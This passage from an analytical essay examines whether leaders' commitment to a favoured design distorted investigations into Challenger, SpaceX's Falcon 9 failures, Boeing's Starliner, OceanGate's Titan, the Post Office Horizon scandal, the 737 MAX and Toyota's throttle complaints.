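| New evidence | Tests with a net, which anyone could repeat | Foreign calculations, and reactor data that the designers had withheld | Little about the wave or the preparations |
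| New investigators | Lockwood's crews, then the Bureau itself | The Soviet regulator, followed by INSAG again | A parliamentary commission, then a company task force under outside monitors |
| New leaders or political order | None at the Bureau | The end of the Soviet Union | A new president and government control |

Rear Admiral William Blandy ran the Bureau of Ordnance both before and after it accepted the depth fault. A simple test was enough to change the Bureau's position once it had repeated the test itself, which fits Prendergast's model of yes-men. But the Bureau accepted one fault at a time and needed a new set of tests for each.

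The important evidence about Chernobyl already existed in June 1986, but who could see it and what they could publish later changed. Steinberg's superior at the regulator warned him that a new investigation could have serious political consequences, and an official in the Council of Ministers quietly asked other organisations not to obstruct it. The commission finished before the Soviet Union collapsed, so the collapse cannot fully explain the change, but it is hard to imagine the same inquiry in 1986.

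TEPCO's change is the hardest to explain, because new leaders, government control, outside monitors and the parliamentary report all arrived within a few months. The new president had less to lose by criticising his predecessors' decisions, but he also had less choice after parliament's commission had criticised them in public. Organisations can revise their accounts without such an upheaval, as Anthropic did in 2026 over the cause of its security incidents.

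Repairs can also reveal a cause that the official explanation leaves out. Within six weeks of the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet officials announced that they would add neutron absorbers to the other RBMKs and keep the control rods partly lowered. Steinberg told his superior in 1989 that these changes gave reason to doubt the Vienna account, because they made little sense if the operators were the whole problem. Such evidence is not conclusive, since a careful owner might improve a sound reactor to protect it from bad operators, but the Soviet changes corrected the particular weaknesses that the public explanation had played down or omitted. Outsiders could see some of these changes without access to secret files.

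## Spaceflight failures investigated twice

Soviet engineers knew of the RBMK's weaknesses years before Chernobyl, and NASA's engineers were in a similar position with the space shuttle. Engineers had been arguing about a type of joint in the shuttle's booster rockets for more than eight years when one leaked on 28 January 1986, destroying Challenger and killing all seven people aboard. Investigators have also re-examined two more recent failures: the loss of a SpaceX cargo rocket and the troubled first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. SpaceX blamed its own design for another explosion, which makes that inquiry a useful contrast.

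### Why the shuttle kept flying

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a main ring and a backup, sealed each joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 to build the boosters mainly because it was the cheapest bidder. Thiokol ranked last of the four bidders on design, but the officials who selected it praised the double ring as an innovation that made the joint more reliable.

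In 1977, Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water under pressure. Its engineers had predicted that the pressure would close the joints more tightly, but the joints opened, which loosened the rings just when they needed to seal. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed. The Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol kept questioning the measurements, and in August 1985 the two sides were still planning a "referee" test to settle how far the joint opened.

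Marshall's managers accepted in 1982 that the backup ring might not seal once the pressure rose. They reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work unless the parts fit together badly. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, testified that people in the programme considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had".

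By then, hot gas had begun to damage the rings in flight.

| Damage | Why flights continued |
|---|---|
| November 1981: gas eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the review for the next flight |
| February 1984: gas eroded main rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
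| January 1985: on the coldest launch so far, gas got past main rings and heated a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985: a main ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and gas eroded its backup | Marshall blamed a leak test too gentle to reveal a bad ring, and made the test stronger |

The 1984 calculation assumed that the main ring would seal and left a margin of about 5%. When one main ring failed to seal, the erosion was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that this cast doubt on the same calculation for the joints between segments. Mulloy replied that those joints had already had the stronger leak test, so their main rings must be able to seal.

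But the stronger test was causing damage. It blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and during launch these holes focused hot gas into jets. In the joints between segments, engineers had found only one damaged ring from the first nine flights. After they raised the test pressure, more than half of the flights had damage there. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then, after another increase in pressure, to 88%. Marshall and Thiokol knew the test could cause this damage, but they kept it because they wanted proof that the rings were sealing.

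In July 1985, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal restriction that applied until the problem was resolved, and then waived it for every later flight. In August, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on the history of the damage. They called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" and recommended faster work on a fix, but concluded the shuttle was safe to fly in the meantime. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough that NASA should have corrected the problem before the next flight.

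That December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering apparently wanted to clear items open for more than six months. Five days before the accident, Marshall's system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake. Russell's answer is good evidence that a request from above could change the record. But the motive seems to have been to clear old items, and Thiokol's engineers kept working on the joint.

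### Unsayable or unseen

*Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, says the Commission decided that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. If they knew, they kept a cause out of the reviews, but if they didn't, they may have honestly reported what they believed.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had honestly come to believe the O-ring damage was acceptable, and had not suppressed a cause they recognised. She had expected to find managers breaking safety rules under pressure, but she learned that waivers, which look like rule-breaking to an outsider, were routine at NASA.

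Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. When a ring came back damaged, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, studied it, found reasons to think it would stay limited, and formally accepted the risk. The next flight returned safely. Their explanation became the standard for judging later damage, so slightly worse damage seemed close to what they already understood. Engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had taken part in some of these earlier decisions.

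Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's ordinary structure can hide information without anyone intending it. Specialists know things that other departments cannot judge, reports get shorter on their way up, and safety reviewers rely on the people they are reviewing for information. In February 1985, for instance, Lawrence Mulloy gave an 18-page briefing at Marshall that named cold as a factor in the O-ring damage. Later that month, headquarters received a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. According to the Rogers Commission, the people who decided to launch Challenger did not know the O-rings' recent history.

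Even the engineers who worried about the cold had missed the best evidence that it damaged the rings. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), and their managers overruled them. The managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, which showed no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. Challenger's joint was at 31°F, far colder than on any of those flights.

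Other evidence fits suppression better. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing that the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, and he told colleagues who were working on it. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." So engineers could discuss the danger inside Thiokol, but their strongest warnings did not reach the people who could have stopped the flights.

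If investigators are afraid to name a cause, an organisation can protect them from its leaders. But investigators who sincerely consider the damage normal will report that it is normal, even with complete protection. In that case, the organisation needs newcomers who have not accepted the earlier explanations, or someone who will plot all the flights on one graph.

Vaughan's account also raises the possibility that the leaders' commitment made no difference. The shuttle flew with many known anomalies, and NASA used similar procedures to accept them no matter who had chosen the part. To show that the leaders' commitment distorted the O-ring reviews, we would need evidence that reviewers were more lenient about this joint than about parts no leader had championed.

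She does not absolve the leaders, though. NASA had promised a cheap shuttle that would fly often, and she argued that its staff came to see the resulting pressure on budgets and schedules as a normal part of engineering. A bet could therefore lower the standard for acceptable damage without anyone forbidding a finding. This would be difficult to detect. The closed team in the earlier Bayes' rule example could at least have noticed its machine failing more often than it predicted, but at NASA the limit for acceptable erosion rose as the damage got worse, as Mulloy agreed when a commissioner suggested this to him.

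### SpaceX and the broken strut

On 28 June 2015, a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket broke up a little over two minutes after launch on CRS-7, a cargo mission to the International Space Station. SpaceX ran the investigation, and NASA had a non-voting member on the team. About three weeks later, SpaceX blamed a strut that held down a helium bottle inside the upper stage's liquid oxygen tank. When the strut broke, the bottle shot upwards and burst the tank. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the strut should have withstood 10,000 pounds of force but had failed at 2,000, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA releases summary of investigation into SpaceX’s 2015 launch failure* (2018). In a statement that SpaceNews published, the company called its conclusions preliminary and said it would stop using those struts and check its other parts more thoroughly.

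NASA's Launch Services Program also carried out a separate review, which NASA summarised in its *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018). The reviewers built their own timeline of the failure, which had taken less than a second, and tested explanations that SpaceX had not favoured. In one, oxygen leaked into the gap around a pipe and picked up enough heat from the surrounding fuel to make the oxygen in the pipe boil and erupt. Tests at Marshall showed that this could not have happened fast enough. The reviewers eventually agreed with SpaceX that a helium bottle had probably come loose and burst the tank.

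SpaceX and NASA's reviewers disagreed about why a bolt at the end of the strut had broken. SpaceX thought a defect in the metal was the most probable cause. NASA's reviewers thought that damage during manufacture, incorrect installation or accidental damage was equally credible. They also found what they called a "design error". SpaceX had used an industrial-grade bolt instead of an aerospace-grade one in a place where it would be extremely cold and under heavy load. The company had not adequately screened or tested the bolts, and had disregarded the manufacturer's advice to use one four times as strong as the job required.

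Both explanations could be right, since a defective bolt is more dangerous when the company does not test its bolts. On Musk's figures, a fourfold margin might not have been enough for a part that broke at a fifth of its rated strength, so better screening would probably have helped more. In NASA's summary, the reviewers attributed the failure to the design error in one sentence but called it only a "credible" cause in another. The news report *NASA Investigation Linked 2015 Falcon 9 Failure to Design Error* used the stronger claim.

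SpaceX publicly blamed a supplier's faulty part, while NASA's reviewers also examined the decision to rely on that part. NASA had a stake in the matter because it had booked the same type of rocket for a satellite called Jason-3, but that gave it little reason to invent a fault. SpaceX and NASA dealt with all the credible causes before Jason-3 flew in January 2016, but NASA didn't publish its summary until more than two years after the flight. Until then, the public had only the explanation that blamed the supplier.

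### SpaceX blames its own design

On 1 September 2016, another Falcon 9 exploded on its launch pad in Florida while crews were fuelling it for an engine test. Nobody was hurt, but the explosion destroyed AMOS-6, an Israeli communications satellite. This time SpaceX had a clear technical bet at stake. Since the previous December, it had been chilling the rocket's liquid oxygen to about −207°C, far below its boiling point, so that more would fit in the tank. The extra oxygen helped the rocket carry heavy satellites and still have enough propellant left to land its first stage for reuse, which SpaceX's business plans depended on.

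SpaceX led the inquiry, and American government agencies took part, including the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents. The company published its findings on 2 January 2017 and again blamed a helium bottle in the upper stage's oxygen tank. These bottles had an aluminium lining inside a carbon-fibre wrap. The lining could buckle and leave pockets under the wrap, where the very cold oxygen collected. SpaceX had also been loading helium cold enough to freeze some of that oxygen. When the bottle filled, it trapped the oxygen against the fibres, and friction or a breaking fibre could ignite it.

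SpaceX could have looked harder for someone else to blame. That autumn, The Washington Post reported that a SpaceX employee had asked to inspect the roof of a nearby building used by SpaceX's main rival, because the company's video showed something odd there. Air Force investigators checked the roof and found nothing connected to the explosion.

This case counts against the claim because SpaceX had the same chief executive during both inquiries and had far more invested in very cold propellant than in a type of strut. If commitment were the main influence on its findings, we would expect it to have been franker about the strut than about the propellant. Other differences may have mattered more. SpaceX made the helium bottles itself, so it had no supplier to blame. It could also make a bottle fail in tests by changing how it loaded the helium, which made the cause hard to dispute. After two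 losses in 15 months, customers would have been less willing to accept another explanation that blamed a bad part.

The finding also did not require SpaceX to abandon its bet. The company returned to an earlier way of loading warmer helium and planned to redesign the bottles to prevent buckling, but it kept the very cold oxygen. Its leaders could therefore admit that their propellant had contributed to an explosion while giving up fairly little. We do not know whether they would have been as frank if the only solution had been to give up the extra performance.

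### Starliner and the second provider

Abandoning Boeing's Starliner would have left NASA without the second way to send astronauts to the space station that it badly wanted. In 2014, NASA awarded Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to develop separate spacecraft, so that one would be available if the other was delayed or grounded, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). SpaceX's capsule first carried astronauts in 2020. NASA was therefore committed to its strategy of funding two spacecraft more than to Boeing's design, but the strategy depended on that design working.

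On Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, a clock error made the capsule fire its thrusters excessively, and ten of them failed. NASA classified the flight as a "high visibility close call" and announced an assessment of Boeing's workplace culture, so it did not limit its inquiry to the clock error. In 2021, 13 valves stuck before a second flight could launch. When Starliner flew again in May 2022, three thrusters failed, but the mission otherwise went mostly to plan.

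Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, criticised the inquiries into these flights in a letter to staff reported by NASASpaceflight (2026). He wrote that they had often stopped after finding and fixing the direct cause, or had accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly". In some cases even the direct cause they identified was wrong, because investigators had not followed the data far enough.

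In June 2024, Starliner carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA later sent Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025, which finished its report that November, and NASA published the report on 19 February 2026. The investigators identified three root causes, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely to understand the spacecraft. Boeing had done too little systems engineering, the work of making the parts function together, so the thrusters operated outside the range covered by their qualification tests. NASA's Commercial Crew Program also had a culture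 of wanting two providers to succeed, which led it to accept more risk.

The investigators cited tests from before the 2019 flight showing that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. They wrote that NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and so misjudged its seriousness. The clock error may have made the heat easy to overlook in 2019, because thrusters that fire too often can be expected to fail. That error was a much less convincing explanation for thruster failures after the 2022 flight.

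The team also interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. Witnesses commonly believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. While the astronauts were at the station, some staff felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One interviewee compared opposing the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill". However, the investigators also found that these discussions were mainly about crew safety, and NASA eventually decided against bringing the astronauts home on Starliner.

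### Twenty months to call it a mishap

A Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category of accident, covers losses of at least $2 million and any unexpected loss of controlled flight. Starliner's crewed flight met both criteria, and its costs exceeded the threshold a hundredfold. But NASA did not declare a mishap until it released the report, 20 months after the flight. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the original decision not to declare one. He also acknowledged internal pressure to keep Boeing on track, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner* (2026).

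Some managers may have had more innocent reasons. Finding faults is the purpose of a test flight, the crew had regained control, and nobody was injured. But a Type A mishap requires an independent investigation, so the decision not to declare one left the Commercial Crew Program to investigate itself at first. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, said that an earlier declaration would also have made it much clearer, while the astronauts were still in space, who had the authority to decide how they would return.

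The team that wrote the report was independent of the programme but not of NASA, which appointed it and published its findings. Isaacman said NASA had redacted the report where the law required and where Boeing directed. The Space Review found that the sections on thruster failures and helium leaks had lost many details and most of their illustrations. The sections on management had fewer redactions, so readers can check the criticism of NASA's culture more easily than the criticism of Boeing's design.

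Isaacman may also have been biased, since he had flown to space twice on SpaceX's capsule. The investigators finished their report before he took office, so any bias of his cannot explain their findings, but it may have affected how forcefully he presented them.

Engineers were still investigating the technical causes when NASA released the report. By October 2026, they had concluded that heat had partly vaporised one of the propellants on its way to the thrusters, and that valve seals had swollen and restricted its flow (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*). A defect in the valves' design and manufacture had left the seals poorly supported. Boeing has added heat protection and changed the software so that the thrusters fire less often, and it will redesign the valves before astronauts fly again. The next flight is due in January 2027 without a crew,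 and the next crewed flight is due in mid-2028.

NASA replaced some of the programme's leaders soon after the report, according to the Miami Herald. It has kept the goal of two providers, and in September 2026 it restored the option of two later Starliner missions, which it had made less certain in 2025. Keeping the goal is reasonable because a spare spacecraft is valuable. Wilmore and Williams flew up on Starliner and came home in a SpaceX capsule. But NASA's investigators will face the same pressure if the January flight goes badly.

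### The five conditions applied

None of the four cases meets all five conditions for distortion by a technical bet.

| Condition | Challenger | CRS-7 | AMOS-6 | Starliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders had committed to the design | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Mainly to having two providers |
| Investigators had evidence against it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They omitted it or played it down | Played it down | Yes, in public | No | Apparently, after the uncrewed flights |
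| A later outside inquiry blamed it | Yes | Yes, as a credible cause | No | Yes, though NASA appointed the team |
| Evidence shows that commitment was the reason | No | No | Does not apply | Partly |

It is doubtful whether CRS-7 meets the first condition, because SpaceX's leaders were committed to building rockets cheaply, not to one type of bolt. A company with no such commitment might also blame a supplier, if only to avoid paying for the loss.

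The evidence of motive is strongest for Starliner, because witnesses and NASA's administrator linked the programme's interests to particular decisions. But that evidence concerns how much risk NASA accepted, how its staff argued about the astronauts' return and why nobody declared a mishap. It does not explain why the inquiries into the uncrewed flights missed the root causes, which Isaacman, in his letter, blames on a lack of rigour. The working papers from those inquiries might reveal more, particularly if overheating was listed as the cause in an early draft and a manager asked for a narrower one.

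## Companies that could not blame their own product

OceanGate, a small American company, sold dives to the wreck of the Titanic and owned only one submersible that could reach it. On 18 June 2023 the submersible, Titan, imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting. The British Post Office and Boeing, though far larger, also each depended on a product that a frank investigation might have shown to be unfit for use. Toyota appeared to be in the same position until NASA examined its cars.

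### Carbon fibre and nothing else

Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre tube with walls five inches thick and a titanium dome at each end. According to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), Rush chose carbon fibre because it is lighter than steel or titanium. He expected a light hull to let the submersible carry more people and launch from many kinds of ship. OceanGate's business plan depended on this, because the company wanted a small fleet that customers could charter anywhere in the world. In 2018 the company gave up seeking certification for Titan from a classification society, a private body that checks designs and construction. Rush told a critic that certification was too expensive.

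David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected Titan before its first test dives. On 18 January 2018 he reported that 26 components needed attention. Offcuts from the ends of the hull's tube had visible pores, and their layers were coming apart. Rush met him the next day and recorded their two-hour conversation. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Rush said that Lochridge's view of the correct way to work was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later, and the dismissal letter gave their impasse over the hull as the reason.

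Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency that OceanGate had retaliated against him for raising safety concerns. The company sued him for sharing confidential information. The agency, which had a backlog, never began investigating, and he withdrew the complaint that December.

Lochridge inspected Titan before it failed, so he was not investigating an accident. But his dismissal letter is unusually direct evidence, because it records that leaders removed him for disagreeing with them about the favoured design. None of the navies or space programmes in the earlier cases left a comparable document.

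### The first hull cracks

In April 2019 Rush took three people down to 3,760 metres. One of them, who owned a submersible, heard noises like gunshots and emailed Rush that the sounds suggested a flaw in one part of the hull. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives, partly to collect more sound recordings.

On 29 May a pilot shone a torch behind the hull's lining and found a crack. Tony Nissen, the director of engineering, had already refused to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic, and he now said that nobody could safely repair the hull. A former manager told the Coast Guard that Rush wanted to grind out the crack and dive again within three weeks.

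In a June letter, OceanGate told its customers that it had cancelled the trip because the operator of its support ship had withdrawn. The company did not mention the crack. In July OceanGate fired Nissen. He testified that Rush had told him board members wanted someone to take responsibility, and that it would not be Rush.

That October, OceanGate tested the hull in a pressure chamber and concluded that it could no longer go deep enough to reach the Titanic. Rush told the news site GeekWire in January 2020 that the hull showed signs of fatigue. OceanGate had now blamed its own hull in public, about seven months after finding the crack, but it did not blame the material. The director of engineering suggested building one of the next hulls entirely from titanium, and he testified that the chief operating officer answered that Rush would consider only carbon fibre.

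The company then tested two one-third-scale models of a new carbon-fibre tube. One imploded at a simulated depth of 2,800 metres, and staff stopped the other test at 2,500 metres because the model was about to fail. They blamed wrinkles in the fibre. To prevent them, they built the full-size tube in five layers, each about an inch thick, and hardened each layer in an oven before adding the next. They never tested a model made this way, although the finished hull survived a chamber test equivalent to 4,200 metres.

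After the accident, the NTSB examined offcuts from the finished tube and found long gaps in the glue between some layers and wrinkles that workers had ground flat. Like the early Starliner inquiries, OceanGate's had stopped at a direct cause with a known fix.

### The bang on dive 80

Rush answered doubts about the hull with a monitoring system. Acoustic sensors monitored the hull for the sound of breaking fibres, and strain gauges measured how far it deformed under pressure. He promised the system would give ample warning of a failure. An engineer from the University of Washington told the US Coast Guard that the system could help staff decide between dives whether the hull was still fit to use, but that its designers had not meant it to predict a collapse during a dive.

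On 15 July 2022, Titan was returning from the Titanic on its 80th dive, counting dives made with its first hull. Near the surface, people aboard and in a small boat above heard a loud bang. Five of the eight acoustic sensors recorded peaks of between 18,000 and 26,000 millivolts. The other three recorded almost nothing, and the Coast Guard concluded that they had been dead all season, although the director of engineering at the time believed they worked. Several strain gauges jumped at the same moment. The alarm did not go off, probably because it counted noises regardless of how loud they were.

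The director of engineering was a software engineer whom OceanGate had promoted after firing his predecessor the previous winter. He noticed the shift in the strain readings and told Rush, who had not been on the dive. Rush decided that the hull had moved in its frame. Staff inspected the outside, where a thick coating hid most of the hull, but did not remove the lining to inspect the inside. A contractor doubted Rush's explanation, and OceanGate booked her a flight home. She testified that another director had told her she lacked an "explorer mindset", which that director denied.

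According to the NTSB, Rush told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The experiment was reckless, but it did produce evidence of a change in how the hull responded to pressure. OceanGate plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare because no two followed the same timetable. The NTSB's investigators later plotted the same readings against depth, which determines the pressure on the hull. Up to dive 80, strain had risen with depth in a straight line. On each of the next three dives, the plots for some gauges were curved near the surface and straight further down.

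The NTSB thinks layers of the hull had separated, so they moved independently at low pressure but behaved like a single wall again at high pressure. Damaged gauges were an unlikely explanation because the readings at depth had not changed. OceanGate therefore had evidence of a damaged hull within days of the bang, but nobody there graphed the readings.

The Coast Guard found that nobody on the ship with authority over Titan's safety knew enough engineering to interpret the strain readings. Commitment to the hull helped cause that ignorance, which is usually a competing explanation when an investigation goes wrong. OceanGate had dismissed Lochridge and Nissen, who both doubted the hull, and it had no director of engineering when Titan imploded. Unlike the bosses at Nokia, whose managers hid bad news from them, Rush heard the bad news himself, and the people who brought it tended to leave.

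Rush probably believed what he said about the bang. The Coast Guard's board attributes his decision to keep diving to financial pressure, schedule demands and overconfidence. He was certainly short of money, and he advanced the company $1.85 million of his own between June 2022 and May 2023. But he also kept diving in Titan himself. On a dive in June 2023, six days before he died in the submersible, waves repeatedly slammed it against its launch platform. Two customers worried that the hull had cracked, and they recalled Rush telling them it was basically "indestructible".

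### How sure the two reports are

The Coast Guard and the NTSB gathered evidence together but wrote separate reports, which differ in how confident they are about particular findings. The Coast Guard's board is more confident about what caused the bang, and says the evidence strongly links it to an abrupt separation of the first and second layers. The NTSB writes that dive 80 "likely" caused one or more delaminations.

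The Coast Guard and the NTSB differ more about the following 11 months, when Titan spent the winter uncovered in a Canadian car park and a ship then towed it almost 3,000 nautical miles across open sea. The Coast Guard thinks the cold, the towing and the slamming probably made the damage worse. The NTSB concludes that the hull suffered further damage "of unknown origin" after dive 82. OceanGate had never studied how freezing or towing would affect the hull, and the implosion destroyed the data from the last dive.

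The Coast Guard is more cautious than the NTSB about where the hull gave way. According to the shipping news site gCaptain, the Coast Guard's board named the glued joint at the forward dome and the carbon fibre near the front of the hull as two probable points. The NTSB thinks part of the wall probably buckled, because the wreckage had peeled apart in layers.

Both investigations found fault with OceanGate without having to settle these questions. The NTSB's probable cause begins with the company's "inadequate engineering process", which never established how strong the hull was. This finding concerns how OceanGate built and tested its carbon-fibre hull, and leaves open whether someone else could build a good one.

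Titan nearly meets the five conditions for distortion by a technical bet. Rush was strongly committed to carbon fibre, as the dismissal letter and the refusal to consider titanium show. OceanGate's own files contained evidence of damage, but the company blamed the frame until outsiders blamed the hull. However, no document records why Rush blamed the frame, and he may simply have misread the evidence. He also investigated so little that the case is as much about preventing an inquiry as about distorting one.

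### How a shortfall became evidence of theft

From 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock they should have. If they had less, the Post Office called the difference a shortfall and expected them to pay it.

Subpostmasters' contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. In practice the Post Office treated any shortfall shown by Horizon, its accounting system, as the subpostmasters' fault unless they could prove otherwise, and they could not see most of the records they would have needed. They also had to submit balanced accounts to keep trading. Some who could not find the missing money declared cash they did not have, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting. English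 courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Between 1999 and 2015 they convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

The Post Office behaved like the closed team in the earlier Bayes' rule example. Once it had ruled out the Horizon software as a cause, it treated every new shortfall as further evidence that subpostmasters were careless or dishonest. Horizon's good performance at most branches was a weak defence. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts monthly, and that a software fault creates a serious false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. The system would be right 99.99% of the time but still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 in 15 years.

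In August 2010 Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of branch accounting, wrote a report for senior managers that defended Horizon's integrity against complaints. Ismay later told the public inquiry that the report was not a balanced investigation, because the managing director, David Smith, had asked him for reasons to have confidence in Horizon. The report also gave a reason to avoid an independent review. The Post Office would have to disclose the review in court, and would have to halt its prosecutions if it seemed to doubt its own system.

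Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, in 2012. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but it described two defects that had affected 76 branches. Second Sight then examined individual complaints for a mediation scheme. In March 2015, shortly before Second Sight completed its last report, the Post Office ended the firm's contract and closed the group overseeing the scheme. In that last report, Second Sight criticised the Post Office for taking action against subpostmasters without first finding out what had caused their shortfalls. Second Sight could reach unwelcome conclusions, but the Post Office controlled its pay, its access to documents and how long it could investigate.

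In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that its first version was not remotely robust. The 555 claimants were mostly subpostmasters. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, which Sir Wyn Williams published in July 2025, dealt mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. But Williams also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors.

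Horizon is the strongest case so far. The Post Office had committed itself to the system, and Ismay's report cleared it despite complaints and known bugs. A court later found the system at fault. Ismay's testimony and report give direct evidence for the fifth condition, because he testified to a one-sided instruction and his report explains what the Post Office stood to lose. The remaining doubt is which commitment mattered, since by 2010 Post Office managers were also protecting years of prosecutions and might have defended a system they disliked just as hard.

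### The aircraft that needed no simulator

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training. It agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. Boeing was therefore committed to a commercial promise about the design as well as to the design itself.

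The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people aboard.

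Eight days later, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a bad sensor reading could push the nose down. The bulletin referred pilots to an existing emergency procedure but did not name MCAS, which Boeing described by name in a message four days later. In late November, Boeing publicly stressed that the existing procedure covered the problem and that a different crew had used it to control the same aircraft the day before the crash. That was true, but it directed attention to the pilots.

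Meanwhile, Boeing had begun to redesign MCAS. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, estimated in December that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 a bad sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died in the crash.

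The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its final report in September 2020. The report described Boeing minutes from 2013 in which staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training. It also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system misfired, and judged the result catastrophic. The majority accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight. Boeing replied that it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and its own mistakes, and that the revised aircraft had gone through intensive review. The committee's leading Republicans called the report partisan.

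The minutes are good evidence that the promise about training influenced how Boeing described MCAS before the Lion Air crash. They are weaker evidence about the investigation afterward. Boeing's engineers identified MCAS as a problem and started changing it within weeks, so the company's internal diagnosis included the design. But it played down the urgency and the possibility that pilots needed more than a bulletin. Boeing did not recommend simulator training for all MAX pilots until January 2020. The case meets the first, second and fourth conditions, but it meets the third only for what Boeing said in public. Nobody has produced a document showing that the training promise determined the wording of the November messages.

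### Toyota and the fault that NASA could not find

In 2009 and 2010, many Americans suspected that Toyota was hiding an electronic fault. Drivers reported cars that sped up by themselves, and Toyota had replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine with an electronic throttle, a new technology in which it had invested heavily. The company recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick, but it insisted that the electronics were sound.

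The American road safety regulator asked NASA to investigate. Its engineers spent ten months studying the throttle, including more than 280,000 lines of software, and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous high-speed incidents, but said this did not prove that such a fault could not occur. The regulator concluded that floor mats and sticking pedals were the only known causes of those incidents, and thought many other drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

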